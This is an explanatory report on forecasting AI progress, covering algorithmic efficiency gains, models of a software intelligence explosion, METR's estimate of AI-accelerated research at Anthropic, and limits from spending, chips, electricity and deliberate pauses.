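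The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Kasparov was rated about 2,850. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer, and its rating fell to Kasparov's level when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did, if the program had existed. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop, enough to expect about 70% of the points against Kasparov.

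Hippke compared the best ordinary chess programs of each period and found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, which is worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gain was smaller on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Hippke also kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for the oldest computers. Comparing Stockfish's 68 MIPS with Deep Blue's 3 million (Moravec's figure) gives a 44,000-fold gain, but this overstates the improvement in algorithms because Deep Blue used simple methods and got its strength from special chips.

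For chess, then, McCarthy was right that existing computers were fast enough and only the program was missing. But Stockfish's developers improved the engine by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994. That supports Moravec's view that fast machines make good programs easier to find.

### Measuring progress in language models

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute a neural network needed to match AlexNet at classifying photographs fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times as powerful over those seven years.

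Language models are harder to compare, because nobody trained the networks of 2012 at anything like today's scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere fitted a scaling law to published results for 230 models, counting better methods as extra parameters and data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But newer models usually had more compute as well as better methods, so a statistical fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

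Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product, which included the gain from replacing LSTMs (the language networks used before the transformer), was 21.7-fold, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold.

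They argue that the rest arises because the gains from the largest improvements grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Dividing compute between model size and training data by the Chinchilla rule contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold.

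The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because it is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a model with 29 million parameters takes only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the Chinchilla rule. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with compute would change the answer a great deal. Better settings for large LSTMs might also exist, since few people have looked for them. The study left out improvements in training data, which saved more compute than newer models did in Patel and Han's experiments.

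Converting these results to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. The last row assumes that Patel and Han's gains from data and from models multiply, which is probably optimistic.

| Comparison | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifiers, AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Published language models, statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 2.5- to 2.8-fold |
| Language models at each year's usual compute, reconstructed from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
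| Language models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, same reconstruction | 2012–2023 | 1.3-fold |
| Language models trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |

If algorithms improved threefold a year, Epoch AI's figure from earlier, a 100-fold gap would close in a little over four years with no growth in compute. It would take about seven years at 1.9-fold a year and over seventeen at 1.3-fold.

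### Savings that appear only in large runs

Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to illustrate how an algorithm can save a larger share of compute at larger scales. In the example, mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A university lab with the smaller budget would save 9% of its compute, and a large company with the larger budget would save 75%.

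Now suppose researchers invent the method when the largest runs use 10²⁰ FLOP, and training compute then grows fivefold a year. After about seven years, the largest runs use 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method's benefit has grown from 1.1-fold to fourfold. Algorithmic efficiency measured at the largest scale therefore improves by 20% a year, even though nobody has invented another method. This improvement would not have happened without the extra chips.

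The choice of baseline matters too, as it did with Deep Blue. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement against ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient. A forecaster who applies the 63% to the next generation of transformers is expecting a gain that developers already have.

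If most progress is of this kind, a limit on chips or electricity also slows improvement in algorithms, and treating hardware and software as independent multipliers overstates what software could do alone. Small developers also benefit less than the headline rates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total algorithmic progress over the period may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in a decade.

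### Could AI researchers do without new chips?

Many forecasters expect AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms. Accelerating progress of this kind on fixed hardware is called a *software intelligence explosion*, and it could remove the limit set by computing power much faster than anyone can build chip factories.

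In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because doubling the research effort then more than doubles efficiency, which outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is below 1, that difficulty grows too fast and progress slows down. Scale-dependent methods make estimates of r too high for a software intelligence explosion, because past efficiency gains came partly from growing training runs, which would hardly grow during such an explosion.

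Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the error is small, and illustrates it with another invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

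The error is modest because the company compares methods one year apart, while Gundlach's team compared methods from different decades. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like the company's first one. He wants companies to publish both calculations, since outsiders can't tell how much the results differ.

Even a modest correction can change the conclusion when r is close to the threshold. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, which is still well above the threshold.

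This calculation treats research input as a single quantity, but researchers need both labour and compute for experiments. If hardware is fixed, AI can increase only the labour. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a × Lᵖ + (1 − a) × Kᵖ)^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. Y, L and K all equal 1 today. The substitution parameter p describes how well one input can replace the other. At p = 1 they are interchangeable. At p = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ, in which more labour always speeds up progress, but by less and less. When p is negative, fixed compute limits the pace of progress, however much labour there is. In the table, compute is constant and both inputs have equal weight.

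| Substitution parameter p | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ 16-fold with a thousand times the labour but hardly at all with ten times, so early experience with AI researchers will provide little evidence about which value of p is right.

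In a 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argued that the ceiling is higher and further away than such functions suggest. Economists estimate p from ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment changes modestly, so their estimates are a poor guide to what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and has time to reorganise the work. Better researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing more promising experiments, stopping bad ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. As algorithms improve, each experiment needs less compute. Davidson also noted that algorithmic progress did not slow down, even though the compute needed for an experiment at the largest scale grew so much that laboratories could not run many more of them.

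Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if their results hold at large scale. A small test would have shown the transformer's advantage, since it was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny runs. A method that starts with a 1.1-fold advantage, as in Davidson's example, would be easy to miss, and some methods may do worse than existing ones until the run is large enough. AI researchers could fit trends to several small runs, as people already do, but they would still need some large runs to check those trends.

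In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they measured total research compute, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead measured how many experiments that compute could run at the scale of the largest models, the two appeared to be complements, which implies a ceiling on what more labour can achieve without more compute. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the research has to be done at full scale, which the data from these companies can't show.

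### The pace of research at Anthropic

The best direct evidence about AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

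Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ability score in the earlier table of losses. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.

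When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in the speed of progress, could explain the results from public models alone. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

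METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed at the start, in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but researchers told METR they saw early signs that it could.

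Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This information would help most in estimating r or p.

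In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

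Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling research labour. If training compute and algorithms had each contributed half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

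Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. With a Cobb–Douglas function, equal weights and no extra compute for experiments, the necessary increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress:

2² to 3² = 4- to 9-fold

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, so the match only weakly supports her estimate.

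Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their extra ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which leaves compute for experiments as a possible cause. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

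algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute for experiments grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. Under the same formula, for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers 5.3 times as productive if compute for experiments stayed the same, but only 2.5 times as productive if that compute also grew 2.5-fold.

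Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, without direct evidence that it happened. Chips are scarce, and a chip used for an experiment cannot train the next model or serve customers at the same time, so Anthropic may have added fewer chips to experiments than the formula recommends. AI would then deserve more of the credit. In a sense, AI also caused the compute-driven part, since Anthropic would not have moved the chips if AI had not produced more ideas worth testing. But that part does not count toward a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on having more chips to move.

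Whatever its cause, the acceleration closes a computing gap sooner. If Anthropic's ability score rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, a score that rises twice as fast means the gap closes in half the time. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth used earlier, a 1,000-fold gap lasts 2.9 years. It lasts a year and a half if the score rises twice as fast, and about two years if it rises 1.4 times as fast. These figures apply only to tasks with clear answers, because METR did not establish how far the result extends to other work.

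Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is compatible with Davidson's view that labour can largely replace experiments, but also with Tadepalli's, because Anthropic can keep giving its researchers more chips. Distinguishing between the two views would require observing a company whose AI researchers kept improving while its compute for experiments stayed the same.

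## How long money, chips and electricity can keep growing

Anthropic can keep giving its researchers more chips only while manufacturers can make them, somebody pays for them and there is electricity to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The total had tripled in a year, so two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old. Some of it was not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six.

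Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. In 2023, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold, compared with an average of 3.3-fold since 2022 in Epoch AI's earlier data. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will grow at about the same rate, because recent purchases make up most of it.

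### Spending and better chips

New capacity depends on how much companies spend and how much computing each dollar buys. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year and reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027.

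Chips bought since 2023 have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying this by the growth in spending gives

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

which is also the measured growth in new capacity. The match is closer than one should expect, since capital spending also pays for buildings and for computers that do no AI work.

The figure of 1.49 may be too high for a long forecast. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval from 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one big jump cannot establish a trend. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, with the same growth in spending, new capacity would grow 2.2-fold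 a year.

Developers have also gained speed by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. The figure of 1.49 excludes this gain, because an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one in that figure. By 2025 developers had used up most of the gain, because a number can hardly have fewer than 4 bits and still be useful.

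### A larger share of the world's chips

A leading laboratory's computing power can also grow faster than the world's supply if the laboratory takes a larger share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later. The electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth. The world's total compute only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third.

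The table gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column assumes 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
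| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had 38% of the total. Google and Meta used some of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Much of the remainder probably ran smaller developers' language models and AI for biology, robotics and video. Some of this computing power can be rented. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and renting it required no new chips.

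This kind of growth has an obvious limit. In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. Their share rises by a factor of 4/3 a year, so it doubles in

ln(2) ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

which Epoch rounds to 2.5. After five years they hold about 84%, and after 5.6 they would need every chip in the world. Their share of *new* chips has to rise even faster. If no chips wear out, the two companies take 30% of the chips sold in the first year and 95% of those sold in the fifth.

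The newer figures shorten these times. If the world's capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, the share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 100% in 3.4 years. If all five laboratories try to grow fourfold a year, starting from 38%, they reach 100% in about two years. Both estimates count from the end of 2025, so the laboratories could hit this limit in 2028 or 2029.

Spending on AI and the supply of chips and electricity for it were still growing fast in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But OpenAI expects its electrical capacity to reach only the low tens of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If its chips also become 40% more efficient each year, its compute would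 grow about 3.5-fold a year.

### Why spending has to slow

Once the laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To sustain fourfold annual growth with chips that improve 1.3-fold a year, total spending would have to triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach about $29 trillion after three years. By Epoch's figures, $1 trillion is about 3% of annual US output, so $29 trillion would be nearly all of it. Even if chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would reach $19 trillion after three years.

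The hyperscalers are already close to spending all the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending depends on borrowing, selling shares or earning more.

Borrowing has been easier than one might expect. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and about $15 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed most of the larger loan. Investors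 charged 5.75% interest on the main guaranteed part and 8.5% on a $4.5 billion part that has no guarantee and is repaid last.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's deal is good evidence for that, because investors lent some of the money backed only by Anthropic's lease payments and the resale value of the chips. It is weaker evidence about sums twenty times as large. A supplier that guarantees its customer's debts would have to pay just when its own sales were falling, so lenders cannot rely on the same few guarantors indefinitely. Broadcom and the investors hope to finance over 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the deal's prices, about $35 billion per gigawatt for chips and $10 billion for buildings, that would take about $900 billion.

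Revenue is the best reason to think that spending could keep rising. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's more than tripled in three months. The careers charity 80,000 Hours calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew at an annualised rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, and that another two and a half years at this rate would bring it to $10 trillion. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* adds that an AI industry with that much revenue could probably do most remote work.

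AI revenue can therefore fund continued fourfold growth only if AI is already transforming the economy. Epoch's *GATE* model includes this feedback between AI's economic effects and spending on AI. If AI remains only a useful tool for programmers and mathematicians, its revenue will level off long before $10 trillion, and spending will level off too.

Compute would keep growing after spending levelled off, but more slowly. If spending kept rising at its recent pace until 2027 and then stayed constant, while chips improved 1.3-fold a year, each year's purchases would still add more computing power than the previous year's. The world's total would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with annual growth then slowing toward 1.3-fold.

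### Electricity

OpenAI ran 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or a little over one kilowatt each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which found that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts when the total was 15 million.

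The chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, demand for power grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4), from 22 gigawatts to about 130 by the end of 2028 and 400 by the end of 2030. The whole United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so the world would have to build power stations on an enormous scale to stay on the trend. For the US alone, 80,000 Hours similarly estimates that chip sales at current levels would raise AI's share of US electricity to at least 4% by 2028, and that ten times as many chips would raise it to 40%.

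Getting power equipment in time is a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for three years uses about $2,600 worth of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price of an H100. If the price of power tripled, a company's total costs would rise by less than a fifth. Equipment is harder to get because demand for gas turbines had been flat for a decade, so their makers were unprepared for customers who wanted several times as many, as Epoch AI co-founder Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

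Data-centre builders have kept up so far. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Since mid-2024, the record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Electrical capacity has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, and the ratio between these rates almost exactly matches the 40% improvement in energy efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study from April 2025, found that the leading machines doubled in performance every nine months, so construction has, if anything, sped up.

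### Chip factories and memory

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every advanced AI chip. Its output of AI chips has grown much faster than its total output because it shifted capacity to them from phone processors. AI chips now use about half of TSMC's most advanced production. After one more doubling they would use all of it, and their output could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The chip industry is running into the same limit as the laboratories, which also grew by taking a larger share of a slower-growing total.

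New factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. 80,000 Hours thinks it possible that, from 2029, ASML working at its maximum could support growth in chip production of only 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 30%,

1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56

so compute would grow by only about half each year.

This forecast may underestimate what very large sums of money can do. TSMC spent $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, a small amount for an industry with trillions in revenue, and it plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 alone. But TSMC is cautious because, as Heim points out, a chip factory that runs below about 80% of capacity can ruin its owner. TSMC has to commit years before it knows whether the customers will come. If it waits until AI companies have trillions in revenue, the new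 chips will arrive years later.

Memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. AI chips need a fast, expensive kind called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years. These companies also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and memory prices rose for all three uses. To make more memory, they need more clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and these take time to build.

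Shortages like this also raise the price of existing chips. In the first months of 2026, the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30%, so laboratories that rent chips got less compute for their money even as chip designs improved. The price per FLOP falls over the long run, but a shortage can offset a year of that decline.

### How efficient can silicon become?

A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 1,000 watts uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is 300 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, but real chips can't get anywhere near this minimum, because a single operation switches many transistors and sends signals along wires between them. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how far the current type of silicon chip could go, allowing for the energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage. They put the limit at roughly 200 times the efficiency of the chips of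 the time. At 40% a year, chips would get there in

ln(200) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 16 years

or around 2039. Progress may slow well before that, since the last improvements are usually the hardest. Still, the physics of silicon leaves enough room for the rest of this decade, and electricity and factories will probably limit AI first. After 2040, a forecaster who assumes that chips keep improving is relying on a different kind of chip.

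### A training run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by then, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Epoch still projects a run of about that size, which would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power.

The figures above make it possible to check this projection. If the run lasts 100 days and the chips work at 40% of their peak speed, it needs

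2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² FLOP/s

or 58 million H100-equivalents. Each took 1.09 kilowatts at OpenAI in 2025, and after five years of 40% improvements would take 0.2, for a total of about 12 gigawatts. A run of 300 days would need about 4. The largest single data centre had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and if the record keeps doubling every seven months it will reach 58 million in late 2029. All of these trends have to continue for several years, but none has to speed up.

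The projection also implies that training runs will grow more slowly. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would take threefold growth a year from mid-2025, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020. Buying 12 gigawatts of hardware would cost over $500 billion at the prices in Anthropic's deal, although the hardware could do other work for most of its life.

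Beyond 2030, everything depends on which limit applies. The table shows how long a further 10,000-fold increase in physical compute would take.

| Growth a year | What would have to continue | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Laboratories gain share, as OpenAI did in 2025 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Laboratories grow with the world's total, at its 2025 rate | 8.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | Laboratories grow with chip sales, at the rate since 2024 | 10 years |
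| 1.5-fold | ASML limits production, and chips improve | 23 years |
| 1.3-fold | Spending on chips stays constant, and chips improve | 35 years |

Growth is unlikely to stay at the rate in any single row. If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, the increase takes about 15 years from the end of 2025. The laboratory could meet some requirements in the two or three years before growth slows, but a slightly larger requirement might take twice as long. This makes the next few years unusually important for forecasts based on compute. According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies will either reach very capable systems by around 2030 or see progress slow down.

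Better algorithms soften this conclusion. If they improve threefold a year while physical compute grows only 1.5-fold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and the 10,000-fold increase would take six years. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some of the largest gains appear only in larger runs, so slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. 80,000 Hours guesses that if growth in both compute and research staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

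### Limits that people choose

Governments and companies can also deliberately restrict compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also control exports of lithography machines. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's total. China therefore had about two million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's total. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Despite the smuggling, the controls have caused a shortage that Chinese developers cannot solve with money alone.

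On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. In his statement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that pretraining would start in January instead of November so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

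The delay probably has little effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group says in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that this is probably slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because Anthropic can continue its research in the meantime, testing algorithms and improving its existing models, and then start the run with better methods. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had planned to spend those weeks on other kinds of training anyway, which outsiders cannot check.

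Restrictions on research have more effect in the group's model. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If continued, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay AI research automation by an estimated two months or so and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. The delay to white-collar automation is longer because each model helps to build the next, so the waits add up.

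*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

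Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap, and the cap cuts that amount 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, capabilities research regains its earlier amount of compute in about a year. If total compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, this takes three and a half years. Such a cap therefore holds research back longest when chips and electricity are already scarce.

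## Would the first human-level systems be rare or plentiful?

A laboratory that trains a human-level system can run only as many copies as its chips allow. Ten copies would change little outside the laboratory, but ten million could do as much work as the office staff of a large country, or speed up AI research. The number of copies depends on how much hardware exists when the system arrives, which depends in turn on whether its developers had been waiting for hardware or for ideas.

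### The argument of 2010

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, who had commented on Moravec's essay in 1998, worked out this connection for a philosophy conference in Munich. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that Moravec and others had used to forecast human-level AI. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives it three premises:

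1. Moore's law will make computers with human-level power cheap, for example by 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, somebody will build human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

If all three hold, the explosion comes by 2070. The conference paper's abstract allows only two decades for the software, which puts human-level AI before 2060.

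Sandberg found the first premise quite plausible. He gave moderate support to the third, because developers can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and humans did not evolve to be good at AI research. Critics usually attacked the second premise. As McCarthy had told Moravec, having a fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to program it.

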